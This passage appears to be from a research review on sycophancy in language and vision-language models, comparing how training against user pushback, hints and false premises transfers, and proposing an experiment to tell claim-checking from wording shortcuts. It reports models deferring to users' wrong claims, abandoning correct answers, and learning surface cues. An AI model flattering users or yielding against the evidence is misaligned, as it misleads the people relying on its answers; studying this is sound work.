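The share of the improvement that carries over is the gain after training on the other form divided by the gain after training on the same form. For GRPO, the share is 27% from hints to pushback, (18.9 − 12.4) / (36.6 − 12.4), and 35% from pushback to hints. For SMART, it is 49% and 68%. Fine-tuning on disagreement tripled accuracy with hints but left the model worse under pushback than no training.

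These shares are approximate. Beigi and colleagues report that SMART gained 31.6 points on hints, which would make its accuracy 38.4% instead of 48.4% and raise the second share to 90%. The models in the same-form columns may also have trained on both forms, in which case the true shares would be larger.

Changing only the wording had a similar effect. The usual pushback in these tests was "I don't think that's right, are you sure". When the user instead said "I am not sure, but I think your answer is incorrect", accuracy was 16.7% with GRPO, 15.3% with edited attention heads and 38.9% with SMART, all well below the same-form figures. Beigi and colleagues don't report how the untrained model did with the new wording, so part of the difference could be because the new wording is more persuasive.

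To test true claims, the user tentatively suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. Llama 2 accepted 35.2% of these corrections after fine-tuning on disagreement, 47.8% after GRPO and 72.1% after SMART. SMART, which transferred best, also led the model to accept the most valid corrections, as would be expected if it improved the model's judgement.

### Text-only tests with other kinds of pressure

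Mohsin and colleagues trained models on explicit claims of authority, such as an opinion from a "Nobel Prize laureate", with separate rewards for resisting pressure and attending to evidence. They tested five models on two kinds of pressure absent from training. After training, wrong answers suggested in the question misled the models 15.9 to 16.9 points less often, but the models gave way to "Are you sure?" only 0 to 4.3 points less often.

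The second result looks much weaker because the models rarely gave way to "Are you sure?" even before training. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 6.2% to 1.9%, a drop of more than two thirds, while its rate for suggested answers fell by a fifth, from 80.3% to 64.1%. In all four models that gave way to follow-up pressure before training, that rate fell by a larger proportion than the rate for suggested answers, although with 200 questions per test the drop amounts to about nine answers at most. After training, the models still adopted a suggested wrong answer more than half the time.

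Mohsin and colleagues also hid the pressure in a story, for example by having the user mention what a teacher or a whole department believes. Llama 3.1 8B improved on factual questions under each of these kinds of pressure. On opinion questions, it didn't improve when the user described years of personal commitment to a view.

In the result closest to false premises, Mohsin and colleagues report that training did not reduce sycophancy about moral judgements or about how users frame their problems. They attribute this to the model having to challenge a premise instead of an authority, but they give no figures. If the result holds for images, a model trained to resist insistent users could still describe a dog that isn't in the image when a question assumes there is one.

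A more invasive method, removing weights from the model, transferred further. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* uses −w × ∂L/∂w to estimate how much setting each weight w to zero would raise the loss L on sycophantic replies. It then removes the 1,000 weights with the highest estimates, except those that matter for ordinary answers. The examples used to choose the weights contained wrong suggestions and expressions of doubt. Removing the weights also reduced deference on an unseen set of questions, with new phrasings, and when the user gave reasons or said they wanted a certain answer. Two common alternatives, classifiers trained on a model's internal activations (probes) and vectors added to those activations, were less reliable under such changes.

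But the pruned models also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources, although no such sources had appeared in the examples. Current commercial models also differ in how readily they accept suggestions from users and reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a suggestion from a source described as trustworthy 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Adopting the suggestion would correct a mistake in half the questions in this comparison. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* also reports that prompts warning only against deferring to users made models follow reliable sources less.

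*Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* found a similar link with images. Models that corrected more of their own errors after a user disagreed also abandoned more correct answers. Broad transfer can therefore mean that a model has become less likely to change its answers in general.

### When training changes deference by accident

Preference optimization can also change how a model responds to pushback even when the training data contain almost no pushback. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found this in the text-only model OLMo-3-7B, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. The model gave up 12% of its right answers under pushback after supervised fine-tuning, and 32% after DPO. Only 4% of the DPO examples had more than one turn, and just 11 examples included a factual correction by the user.

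The data even favoured premise correction. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the premise was true. So the model had some training in telling true premises from false ones, but it still became more likely to yield to pushback. Few pairs provided this training, however, since only about 6% of replies agreed with a view the user expressed.

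Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that wrote the replies. Across 15 pairs of writers, the trained model's rate rose with

ln(s₊ / s₋),

where s₊ is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the preferred replies and s₋ that of the model that wrote the rejected ones. In the largest part of the effect, the preferred replies came from Qwen3-32B, which was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, the author of the rejected ones. Training on those pairs gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies gave 0.6%.

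Deference to pushback rose and fell even though the data contained no pushback, which complicates any account based on wording. This finding is also relevant to vision-language training in which a strong model writes the preferred replies and a weaker model writes the rejected ones, as with ACPO's image descriptions. Such pairs might pass on the stronger model's deference along with its accuracy. Nobody seems to have tested this with images. Antidote avoids the problem because the model being trained writes both replies.

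### Checking the claim or recognising the wording

Gains that shrink when the form of a claim changes have two main explanations. Training may teach a model to check claims against the image, but the model still fails on new kinds of claim because its perception is weak or the task is unfamiliar. Or training may teach it to respond to particular wording, such as by objecting to "I think the answer is" or to questions about an object's colour.

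Several results favour the second explanation, because a habit of checking should not have produced them. Dang and colleagues' models learned to resist explicit hints but not implicit ones. The retuned Antidote model rejected premises about absent objects even when it didn't recognise that the objects were absent. KoNA's models objected to sound questions when they were trained without answerable ones. In Beigi and colleagues' text-only tests, fine-tuning models to disagree with hints made them more likely to give in when users pushed back.

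An experiment in *To See or To Please* suggests that such a response can form easily. To make Qwen2.5-VL-7B rely more on the image, the researchers trained it with DPO on 3,087 pairs in which the preferred reply came from the real image and the rejected one from a blank image. Accuracy fell slightly, from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the study's measure of answering without the image rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. The model had learned to produce text like the preferred replies without using the image. The questions contained no user claims. A second attempt, which used successful written reasoning as the preferred reply, also failed.

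Other results are hard to explain by wording alone. SMART kept at least about half of its gain across forms and still accepted most valid corrections. Mohsin and colleagues trained on blunt claims of authority, and this also helped when the authority appeared only in a story. Among the vision methods, HalluVL-DPO brought performance on rejecting false premises and recognizing absent objects close together.

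Much of the gain from plain fine-tuning on one form of claim seems to come from models responding to the claim's wording. The evidence that models check whether the claim is true is better when training rewards reasoning or requires them to tell true statements from false ones, but most of it comes from text-only models. For many methods, the published tests contain only false claims in familiar forms. A model could correct these either way, so the results don't show which it is doing.

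### A test that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would train copies of one model on different kinds of claim and test every copy on all of them. It could run as follows:

1. Collect pairs of similar images in which a statement is true of one and false of the other. "There are two footballers" could go with a picture of two and a picture of three. Half the pairs would concern objects and half would concern counts.
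2. Ask the untrained model a neutral question about each image, to find out what it can perceive.
3. Turn each statement into a hint, a premise and pushback, with several wordings of each. Keep some wordings out of training.
4. Train six copies of the model, one for each combination of content (objects or counts) and form (hints, premises or pushback), using the same method and number of examples.
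5. Test all six copies on all six combinations, with true and false claims in equal numbers, and then on a matching set of X-rays.

The training data in step 4 should be the ordinary mix for the method under study. If each statement appeared equally often with an image that made it true and one that made it false, wording would not help the model predict the right reply, so it would not learn the shortcut. Training six more copies on such balanced pairs would show how much the shortcut had contributed to the gains. A further control would replace the training images with gray rectangles, as Ye and colleagues did. Any remaining gain could not have come from looking at the training images.

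The discrimination gap can score hints and pushback. For premises, the equivalent is the share of false premises that the model corrects minus the share of true premises that it rejects. The share of the gain that carries over, calculated from these gaps instead of from accuracy, would then fill the grid. For a copy trained on hints about objects, the explanations predict different results:

| Test | The model checks claims | The model responds to wording | The model ignores users |
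|---|---|---|---|
| False hints about objects, familiar wording | Resists them | Resists them | Resists them |
| True hints about objects, familiar wording | Accepts them | Rejects many | Makes no use of them |
| False hints about objects, new wording | Resists them | Often gives way | Resists them |
| Premises about the same absent objects | Corrects them | Answers as before training | Answers as before training |
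| True and false hints about counts | Tells them apart if it can count | Resists both if the wording is familiar | Makes no use of either |

Results such as those from pruned models make the last column necessary. A model that ignores users appears to show good judgement in the rows that contain only false hints. The true hints in the second row reveal the problem, because the model ignores those too.

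Scoring has to account for replies that object to a false premise but still comply with the request. On PVFH-Bench's questions about look-alikes, Seed-2.0-Lite scored 68.6% with one judge model and 54.3% with another. Wang and colleagues found that the model often rejected the object and then gave a position for it anyway. Recording the objection and the final answer separately would avoid this disagreement between judges, and would also catch models that reject a claim and then adopt it.

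Test size matters most for true claims, because correction rates depend on questions the model first answers wrongly, and a strong model gets few wrong. With 100 such questions in a cell, a correction rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two copies of the model could be chance. Harder images would produce more wrong answers, though some would be wrong because the model can't make out the detail at all.

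This limit is most serious for the X-rays. If a model can't tell whether an X-ray shows a fracture when asked neutrally, its response to "I think there is a fracture" can't show whether the habit of checking claims against photographs has carried over to X-rays. Only X-rays that the model reads correctly when asked neutrally can show whether it sticks to its reading when a user makes a false claim.
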